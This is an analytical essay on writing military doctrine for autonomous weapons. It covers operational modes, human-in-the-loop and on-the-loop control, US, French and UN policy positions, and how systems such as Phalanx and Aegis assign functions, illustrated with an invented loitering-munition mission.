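# Doctrines of use for autonomous weapons: operational modes, limits on deployment and powers reserved to humans

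## What a doctrine of use is and what it must settle

A doctrine of use is the set of standing rules that govern who in a military may use a weapon, for what purposes and within what limits. Armed forces have such rules for artillery and aircraft, but the rules are harder to write for autonomous weapons because a machine now computes part of what a soldier used to decide at the moment of firing, and someone must settle beforehand which part. A doctrine for such a weapon has three main parts. Operational modes are settings that each define which functions the machine performs and which the human performs. Deployment limits are the conditions under which nobody may use the weapon or one of its modes. Reserved powers are decisions that only a person in a named role may make, such as cancelling a mission.

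In a hypothetical mission with illustrative numbers, a commander and two operators have 12 loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target. Their task is to search a 20 km² box for armoured vehicles for 30 minutes. May a munition dive on a vehicle that it has found by itself, or must an operator agree first? What if there is a village in the box? If the vehicles drive out of the box in minute 25, who may send munitions after them? A commander who has to work out the answers during the mission will probably get some of them wrong.

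### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, and the loop

Governments have never agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US has fairly precise definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive now under revision because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction therefore depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal on its own, including tracking, timing the shot and homing in.

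A "specific group" means a narrow one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The department's glossary excludes general classes and types of target. "Any armoured vehicle in the box" is a class, so the 12 munitions are autonomous weapons if they select and attack vehicles without further input from an operator, however small the box is. If an operator first selects each vehicle on a screen, the munitions are operating as semi-autonomous weapons.

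Some awkward cases fall in between. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A doctrine has to settle whether each tank is still part of the group that somebody selected, because the American definition does not.

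Identifying, selecting and engaging a target are the critical functions, the ones that lead to the use of force. Holding altitude or keeping radio contact is not critical in this sense. When people speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, they mean the human's place in the critical functions:

- **In the loop:** the weapon cannot engage until a human has acted. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, operators did most of the piloting and gave up control only for the final dive.
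- **On the loop:** the weapon engages by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun, which defends warships at close range, detects, classifies and engages threats without human intervention once the crew has switched it on, and the crew can halt it.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody supervises the engagement after launch. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters in this way since the early 1990s.

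Weapons with a human in the loop correspond roughly to the semi-autonomous category. Weapons with a human on the loop and those with a human out of the loop are both autonomous under the American definition, because a supervisor on the loop can intervene but does not have to.

These labels describe ways of using a weapon at least as well as they describe the hardware. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. So a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one, partly because of its design and partly because of standard operating procedure. A change to the procedure, and perhaps to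 a setting, would make it an autonomous weapon.

Doctrine can move in that direction as well. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor (on the loop). The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it reads more as a description of where targeting is heading than as permission to use such systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

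### Three levels of rules

The rules for the 12 munitions would come from three levels of command, and only the top level is doctrine. The French Defense Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) contains the clearest account of how the levels fit together. The committee has 18 members and advises the French armed forces minister.

Standing doctrine must exist before a weapon enters service. In France, each service's chief of staff decides whether to commission a weapon after consulting the Chief of Defence Staff. The doctrine sets out how the weapon fits into the chain of command, who is involved and how the force keeps the weapon ready. Specialist staffs write it, such as France's Joint Centre for Concepts, Doctrine and Experimentation. In the United States, the services develop doctrine for their own weapons and the Chairman of the Joint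 Chiefs of Staff publishes the joint version. Standing doctrine applies to every mission until someone revises it.

The commander of a particular operation issues the operation order, which specifies who is accountable for opening fire, given the theatre, the missions and the surroundings. In the invented case, the order might make the mission commander accountable for every strike in her sector.

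Below that is the employment framework, which the command draws up for a single mission. It sets the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how units may use force). In the invented mission, the target is armoured vehicles, the limits are the 20 km² box and the 30 minutes, and the constraints might include a distance to keep from the village. The committee wants every partially autonomous weapon to operate within such a framework and to be unable to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes.

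The level a rule belongs to determines who can change it and how fast. According to the committee, a commander may legitimately modify a mission, but changing a weapon's field of employment requires a regulated technical and operational process. So the mission commander could shrink the box or cut the search to 20 minutes, but she could not order the munitions to hunt people on foot if the force had qualified them only against vehicles.

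### What France refuses and what it accepts

The French Defense Ethics Committee classifies weapons by a different test from the American one. It reserves the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for weapons whose programming lets them change their own rules of operation, particularly the rules on engaging targets, and so go beyond the framework humans have set. Such weapons, which France refuses, would also compute decisions without a human commander having assessed the situation. France may, on conditions, use partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS), to which a commander who has assessed the situation assigns tasks such as identification and engagement, within limits of time and space. PALWS must also have technical safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report.

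A PALWS may select and engage targets unaided inside its framework, so the French term "partially autonomous" describes a weapon that is autonomous, not semi-autonomous, by the American definition. The committee acknowledges a similar mismatch with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which counts as autonomous some of what French joint doctrine calls semi-autonomous. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who sat on the committee, names the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, among the existing weapons that could count as PALWS. The 12 invented munitions would also count as PALWS if they had the safeguards, whether or not an operator approves each dive.

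The committee gives different kinds of reasons for refusing LAWS. A weapon that rewrites its own rules would break the chain of command. It would also conflict with a French constitutional principle under which the armed forces are at the free disposal of the President and the government, who answer for their use. Those two objections would hold even if the weapon never made a legal mistake. The committee adds that LAWS would offer no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), an objection that depends more on the state of the technology. Its example is a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers themselves do not always resolve that situation the same way, so it is hard to see what rule a programmer should write. Finally, the committee holds that handing the decision to fire to such a machine would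 contradict the honour, dignity and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves. It would extend the refusal to making and exporting LAWS, but not to research on how to defend against them.

The case for PALWS is mostly military. These systems can react faster than people to missiles or a swarm of small drones, watch large areas for longer, and spare soldiers some of the danger. In return, the committee asks for a clear chain of responsibility, risk analysis, legal checks throughout the weapon's life, training, and formal qualification of the automated critical functions.

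Jeangène Vilmer raises the objection that France has given up something nobody wanted, and calls it legitimate. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no label hides, and that putting a weapon in the PALWS category does not make it acceptable, since that depends on the conditions. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. He agrees that full autonomy would make a weapon too unpredictable to be militarily useful, and the committee records that some experts consider the idea of a machine modifying its own programming an oxymoron. France therefore loses little at present by refusing full autonomy. Nearly all the practical restraint has to come from the conditions on PALWS, and those conditions become rules largely through doctrine.

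Doctrine alone cannot separate accepted weapons from refused ones, though. The French Defense Ethics Committee insists that the difference must not depend only on humans using the weapon properly. It admits that, in exceptional cases, letting a weapon override its specifications may bring an operational advantage, and that a commander might find this acceptable. If proper use were the only safeguard, an accepted weapon could become a refused one when the temptation to override its specifications was greatest. The safeguard therefore has to be partly in the machine and in the organisation around it, through devices, certification or the basic design.

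In the invented mission, the munitions would need both a written rule to stay inside the box and something like a software boundary that neither they nor a hurried operator could move. American practice relies more on human procedure here. The Department of Defense counts some "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

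### The duties that stay with people

Three duties of international humanitarian law apply to every attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) traces them to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and to customary law.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender. A tracked excavator may look much like an armoured vehicle to a sensor.

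Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a tank is a lawful target, but striking it may be unlawful if it is parked against the wall of an occupied house. The law gives no formula for comparing harm with advantage.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to carry out the other two duties. Those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty applies if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the tank while a munition is circling.

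These duties fall on people partly because nobody else can answer for a breach. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, only natural persons can bear criminal responsibility, and a state acts through its human agents. The French Defense Ethics Committee says that a PALWS is a thing and therefore cannot bear responsibility.

States disagree about whether people must also make every judgement themselves. Some read humanitarian law as human-centred, so that only human beings may make the judgements required by distinction, proportionality and precautions. Others take the law to be about effects, and would allow any combination of humans and machines as long as the results are lawful. Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in the law as to how much human involvement it requires, but they conclude that a lawful user must be able to foresee what the weapon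 will do, limit its effects, and trace those effects back to particular people.

Autonomy complicates all of this because the human judgement comes earlier. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to rely on assumptions about later circumstances, and may not know the exact target, place or time of the strike. On the effects-based reading, the two operators could leave the whole search to the munitions if there were good evidence that the results would be lawful. On the human-centred reading, a person has to judge, so the question becomes whether the commander's judgement at launch, made while looking at an empty road, still counts as a judgement about the vehicle that a munition finds there 28 minutes later.

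## What law and national policy already require

The law of armed conflict does not settle whether a judgement made 28 minutes before a strike is good enough, so whoever drafts a doctrine of use has to look elsewhere for an answer. The law does require every armed force, through treaty or custom, to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, and a doctrine cannot waive them. A government's own policy also binds its forces until the government changes it. The agreements states have so far reached at the United Nations on autonomous weapons are not binding, so the drafter decides whatever the law and national policy leave open.

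Treaty obligations also differ between states. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which has the most detailed rules on attacks. Customary law still binds them, but they can dispute which of the treaty's rules have become custom. Allies that use the same munition may therefore have to write different legal limits into their doctrines.

### The American directive

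The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the current public version dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The department does not require a human in the loop. The rule governs design, so a weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgement. Commanders can do that well before any shot, by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target. The glossary does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment", though it defines "fielding" and "operating state".

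Leaving the word open has some merit, because the same directive covers a gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a drone that has half an hour to find a tank. Any fixed amount of human involvement would be wrong for at least one of them. But a drafter cannot use the standard to decide which mode to choose for the 12 munitions. A doctrine under which an operator approves each dive would meet it, and so might one under which the munitions choose for themselves, given good enough evidence about the box and the targets.

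The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, including those that select people as targets. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except in a few exempt categories. These exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, so a weapon that selected people as targets on its own would need both approvals.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed drones, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Suppose the invented unit also flies an unarmed reconnaissance drone whose software picks out likely vehicles and sends their positions to the two operators. The directive's standard probably does not apply to that drone, even though an operator who trusts it is choosing targets from a machine-compiled list. If the force wants rules on how to use the list, it has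 to put them into the doctrine.

On other points the department is much more definite, and a drafter can carry these rules straight into a draft:

- Each weapon must have its own training, doctrine and procedures, and the service must review them periodically.
- The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. They must also show the system's status and come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
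- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask.
- Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training, doctrine and approval.

The rule on combatant commanders gives a doctrine much of its authority. If the doctrine for the 12 munitions allowed only dives that an operator had approved, a command that let them run in an autonomous mode would breach department policy as well as its own service's rules.

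The department has also indicated indirectly how much risk it will tolerate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which does not mean removing all risk by never attacking. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist for particular weapons. Where they don't, the drafter needs somebody senior to commit to one, because otherwise each unit's commander will decide what is acceptable.

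The 2023 revision came ten years after the first version but kept its central standard. The department dropped the word "human" from "human operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The department also created a working group to support the senior review and added the five principles for military AI that the Secretary of Defense had adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" AI is AI that people can disengage or deactivate when it behaves in unintended ways, so an American drafter must include a power to deactivate any weapon that contains AI.

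### An update that has yet to appear

President Trump issued NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. A review is due every year after that. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to draft from. An unpublished version is possible, since the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

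The memorandum contains only hints about what will change. It does not mention the "appropriate levels" standard. The update has to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit a general policy under which agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI. The same policy requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor it and correct it when they need to. A supervisor on the loop can do both. If the new directive relies on that definition, it could permit a good deal of unsupervised target selection without anyone having to acknowledge that the standard had been lowered.

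Just Security argued in July for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Updating them would suit drafters, who have to map every mode of every weapon onto the American categories and would have to redo that work if the categories changed. Given the annual review, drafters should in any case record which version of the directive they used.

### The targeting doctrine and a new command

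The Pentagon did not announce its April 2026 revision of the joint targeting doctrine. The document is not classified, but the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition, so what outsiders know of the new text comes from Bloomberg's account, which NDTV carried.

According to Bloomberg, the revision predicts that humans will shift from initiating actions to monitoring them, and warns that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that reliance on AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It adds material on reducing civilian harm. The revision came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children,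 but Bloomberg could not establish whether it reflects lessons from that war.

The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came out of a process that lasted several years and drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If the official was describing present practice, the statement does not contradict the chapter, which is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, unless the official does not count the gun's software as AI. Drafters can't cite the official's statement as authority for ruling out autonomous target selection, or the chapter's forecast as authority for permitting it, because neither is a rule.

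A proposed Autonomous Warfare Command may soon make it less clear who writes doctrine for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn of 2026. Exactly two months later, the leaders of Project Agincourt, whose chief executive is Owen West, issued a memo with near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the 2023 directive, the services and the Special Operations Command write doctrine for their own weapons. If the new command got the same standing, it might write a single doctrine for loitering munitions, which the Army and the Marines now handle separately. That would make the rules more consistent, but they would be written by an organisation whose purpose is to get autonomous weapons used. The directive does not mention such a command, so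 its overdue update would be the natural place to define the command's role.

### Whether suppliers may set limits

A company that sells AI to a military may set its own rules for how it is used. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The government later issued NSPM-11 while the two sides were still in dispute.

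The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions may last at most a year, and the agency head must report each one to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination rule as aimed at companies that keep limiting government use, and as largely a response to the Anthropic case.

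The government's case against a supplier-controlled off switch is strong. The mission commander is accountable for the 12 munitions while they circle, and she cannot be if a company can ground them in minute 15. The ban on unapproved modification also helps her. A force qualifies a weapon with one version of its software, and an unannounced update could leave it running software that nobody has tested.

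The case is weaker against a company that declines, before any sale, to supply its product for a given purpose, because no commander loses a weapon mid-mission as a result. It is also unclear whether a contractual restriction counts as a "capability to prevent use" under the memorandum. Denying companies that capability also has a real drawback. As The Next Web observes, a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it, and the company may well be the first to learn of a fault.

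An American doctrine therefore has to include its own limits to keep a weapon out of situations where it performs badly, because a supplier's terms of use cannot be counted on to do so. It should also set out how the supplier's warnings will reach an officer who has the power to suspend the weapon.

### What the UN expert group agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties (Italy's Permanent Mission to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). Decisions on this subject require consensus, so a single state can block them.

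A group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the contents to delegates the following week, in the automatic transcript that forms part of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include:

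- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- an affirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, so that their use complies with the law applicable in armed conflict, and an account of how people exercise both;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, resting on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances;
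- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The characterisation is the part most relevant to operational modes. The chair stated his understanding of it before the adoption, and his remarks are in an automatic United Nations transcript. The test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and did not adopt them. The characterisation provides separately for a "specific group of targets", which the chair took to mean a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and the machine selects which members of it to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation.

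That is close to the American line between a formation and a type of target. "Any armoured vehicle in the box" fails both tests. The chair's reading seems to classify weapons by capability more strictly than many users would. If the munitions have an autonomous mode, they would probably count as lethal autonomous weapons even when the operators approve every dive. American policy has much the same effect because its senior review also covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a force cannot easily take a weapon out of either category by promising to use it carefully.

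To reach consensus, the group dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group also narrowed the scope from all of international law to humanitarian law alone. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria's delegate complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had brought changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

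A requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects preserves some of what "predictability" would have covered. The US Department of Defense also requires its own weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and it includes traceability and reliability among its AI principles. An American drafter must therefore still satisfy, as national policy, several of the conditions that the United States reportedly helped to weaken in the international text. The United States may prefer national policy partly because it can change that policy alone.

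Earlier drafts do not reliably show what states accepted. The group had agreed to the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

### How governments read it

Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 loitering munition, gave the most detailed reading of the elements on the last day. According to the UN transcript of the session, its delegate said Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. The delegate said these references should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. Türkiye read another paragraph as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters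 that a human has already authorised. It also interpreted "must" as restating only duties that each state already has, and refused to accept that the passages in question express settled customary law.

This is one state's interpretation, and the chair's agreement to put it in the record is not an endorsement. Its central claim is modest, since a rule of constant, direct control at every phase would exclude most homing missiles, and the chair's summary of the elements contains no such rule. Whether authorisation at the start is enough is less clear. Türkiye referred to mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being", and a commander who has approved the box, the 30 minutes and the target type could argue that each dive falls within such parameters. But the delegate's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are different from choosing a vehicle to destroy.

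Russia wants even less from the elements. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. He said human control was important for complying with humanitarian law, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. On that view, almost any doctrine is acceptable if the state that wrote it considers it a form of human control.

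China's position is harder to classify. In September 2026 it welcomed the report, supported continued development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. But in 2018 it had proposed a very narrow description of the weapons at issue, whose features included having no human intervention throughout the task and being impossible to stop once started. The 12 munitions would fall outside that description as long as somebody could call them off. A ban based on it would restrict hardly any weapons that a military wants to buy, and the French category of refused weapons has the same problem.

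Since at least 2022, France's official position at the UN has been to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. It proposed this jointly with Germany and five other European states that year. Like the ethics committee's advice, this position suggests that nearly all of a French drafter's work will concern the weapons to be regulated.

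In 2022 Britain set a standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a set of internal rules on making military AI dependable. The British phrase leaves about as much open as the American "judgment over the use of force", although "involvement" sounds slightly closer to the act of firing. In September 2026 Britain's delegate called for a mandate that would preserve the consensus and bring in legal, military and technical expertise, but took no position on whether the result should be legally binding.

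Austria did take a side when its delegate told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. The delegate added that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, and that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Türkiye's and Russia's readings suggest that this worry is well founded. Both states can accept a text that requires human control because each keeps the right to decide what the words mean.

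### Two more years of talks

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, with a binding protocol as one possibility, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had unsuccessfully proposed going straight to negotiations on a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports.

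Much of the argument was over which verb to use. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", and the participants settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate". A state that agrees to develop an instrument, rather than to negotiate a treaty, has not accepted a treaty as the intended outcome and can still hold out for a declaration.

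RTS named the United States and Russia as the opponents of a binding text, and advocates at the conference blamed both, among other major military powers, for resisting stronger language. The Russian delegation's own statement from September supports this. The evidence about the United States is second-hand and comes partly from campaigners, but the accounts agree with one another and with what Human Rights Watch reported about the September session. Türkiye should be counted as an opponent too, since it had stated on the record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

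The opponents were outnumbered, but under a consensus rule majority support was not enough. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the convention, more than half its membership. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, while acknowledging that the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

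In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed the draft elements but asked for several critical additions. After the conference, it regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others.

A drafter has no new international rule to apply yet. But a munition that enters service in 2027 will probably still be in use when the expert group reports in 2028, and any instrument is likely to start from the elements that all the parties have already accepted. It would therefore be prudent to record now, for each operational mode, who exercises control and judgement, when they do so, and what they know about the weapon's likely effects. Any binding protocol would apply only to the states that join it, and those that most strongly opposed the word "negotiate"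 could stay out.

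## Defining the operational modes

A record of who controls a weapon, and when, has to cover each mode separately, because the answer changes whenever an operator changes a setting. "The munitions operate under human supervision" is too vague to serve as a definition. One unit could read it as permission to watch while the munitions attack, and another as an order to approve each attack.

### Six functions, each with an owner

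A usable definition starts from a list of functions. For the 12 munitions in the invented mission, six are enough:

- search: cover the box and notice objects that could be targets;
- identify: establish what an object is and whose it is;
- rank: choose which target to attack first, and with which munition;
- engage: start the dive;
- assess: judge whether the target needs a second munition;
- stop: call off a dive or the whole search.

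Militaries already break attacks down in much the same way. American joint targeting doctrine has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), as Cherry and Johnson explain in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, an American specification for the manuals of warships' combat systems, has a similar list that runs from detection to the assessment of an engagement. The specification applies the same list to every mode. This practice is worth copying because a reader can see at once how two modes differ if the functions stay the same and only who performs them changes.

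Neither list has a separate entry for stopping an attack. A crew firing a gun by hand doesn't need anyone assigned to this, because it stops by not firing. But an autonomous weapon keeps attacking unless someone intervenes, so the definition has to assign someone to stop it.

The definition of each mode should assign every function to one party, because calling a function "shared" leaves open what happens if one party does nothing. When the machine proposes a target for the operator to confirm, the definition should also state whether the proposal lapses or goes ahead if the operator does not respond.

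The definition also needs rules on who may order the mode, under what conditions, how the crew can see that it is active, and what returns the weapon to a safer mode. The French Defense Ethics Committee wants doctrine to base the conditions partly on technical and operational performance criteria. A condition should therefore be one an operator can check, such as "visibility above 3 km" rather than the vague "good visibility", and tests must have shown that 3 km is enough.

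The rule for returning to a less autonomous mode also needs to specify what triggers the return and who is responsible for it. Cherry and Johnson give a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of full autonomy, but note that it can revert to semi-autonomous operation when it gets trapped and needs a person's help. A munition with a fogged camera could likewise suspend autonomous attacks and send its images to an operator.

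Two of the French committee's guidelines cover gaps that a drafter could easily miss when writing rules for a group of munitions. The committee would not let one weapon assign another a mission that departs from the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated that mission. It also asks for clear conditions on machine learning during a mission. A munition that retrains itself in flight may identify vehicles differently in minute 25 than it did in testing, even though the screen still shows the same mode. For 12 munitions that fly for half an hour, the simplest condition is to forbid learning in flight.

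### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot divide the work

Phalanx has the simplest modes because the gun does only one job. In automatic mode, it engages targets by itself unless the crew halts it. In manual mode, it does nearly all the same computing but leaves only the firing to an operator, who must press a button.

Crews can accept the risks of the automatic mode largely because the gun fires at a narrow set of targets. Cherry and Johnson point out that this makes the land-based version, which fires at incoming rockets, shells and mortar bombs, much less likely to hit a civilian object. Very little else in the sky moves like a mortar bomb, so the gun's targets are easier to distinguish than armoured vehicles, which resemble many other things on a road.

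Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships, covers everything "from detection to kill", according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and its radar can track more than 100 targets while also guiding missiles. No crew could assess 100 tracks individually in a few minutes, so operators enter doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that set automatic actions for any target meeting specified conditions. An invented example might read: if a track is within 20 km, below 100 metres, closing at more than 250 metres per second and sending no friendly identification code, fire two missiles at it.

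An Aegis ship can therefore operate in more than one mode at once. The crew can have the system react automatically to fast, low tracks while making its own decisions about a slow aircraft at high altitude. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* uses the term "doctrine management function" for the feature that lets people manually enter rules to select and adjust the automated reactions. "Doctrine" here means computer parameters, which will not necessarily match the doctrine of use written for people.

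The officer who writes a doctrine statement is deciding about targets that have not yet appeared. This is consistent with a 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press, which argues that the Pentagon should define human judgement across the whole engagement and not fixate on what an operator can do after activation. A mode definition should therefore name who may write such rules, who checks them and who activates them. But early judgement works for Aegis because speed, height and course distinguish an attacking missile fairly well. For the munitions, the power to intervene after activation still matters a great deal, because no such rule could have let the mission commander foresee at launch that a bus would pull up beside a tank.

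Patriot, an American ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, lets the crew choose between ordering each launch and having the system launch unless somebody stops it. The software classifies each tracked object in both modes, so switching from automatic to manual offers limited protection to an aircraft misclassified as a missile, as happened to a British jet in 2003. A person assigned the "engage" function may therefore have less control than the table indicates if the machine performs the "identify" function.

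The specification for ship manuals also requires them to describe capabilities and limitations in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation for each of the ship's principal missions. Doctrines for munitions should do the same, because a commander choosing a mode needs to know how many vehicles two operators can check in 30 minutes, and how often the machine mistakes an excavator for a tank when they don't check.

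### Weapons control statuses

Air defenders also use a weapons control status, which sets how sure they must be before they fire. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* defines three statuses. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only when they are under attack or receive a formal order.

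The commander of the wider defence sets the status. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory paper, describes it as one of three tools for managing an air battle, along with warning conditions and fire control orders. The area air defence commander can delegate authority over all three down to the tactical level. Units keep the right of self-defence whatever the status, although this may not extend to defending others. The right of self-defence allows a Phalanx to stay in automatic mode under weapons hold, because a missile flying at the ship is an attack on it.

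The self-defence exception does not cover the 12 munitions, because a vehicle on a road is not attacking them. Under weapons hold, any mode in which they attack by themselves therefore has to be off. Weapons free, which permits attacks on anything "not identified as friendly", is even less suitable. It is workable in the air, where friendly aircraft send identification codes and follow agreed routes, but on the ground it would include every tractor in the area. An attack on that basis alone would breach the duty of distinction, so the doctrine should rule out weapons free for this weapon.

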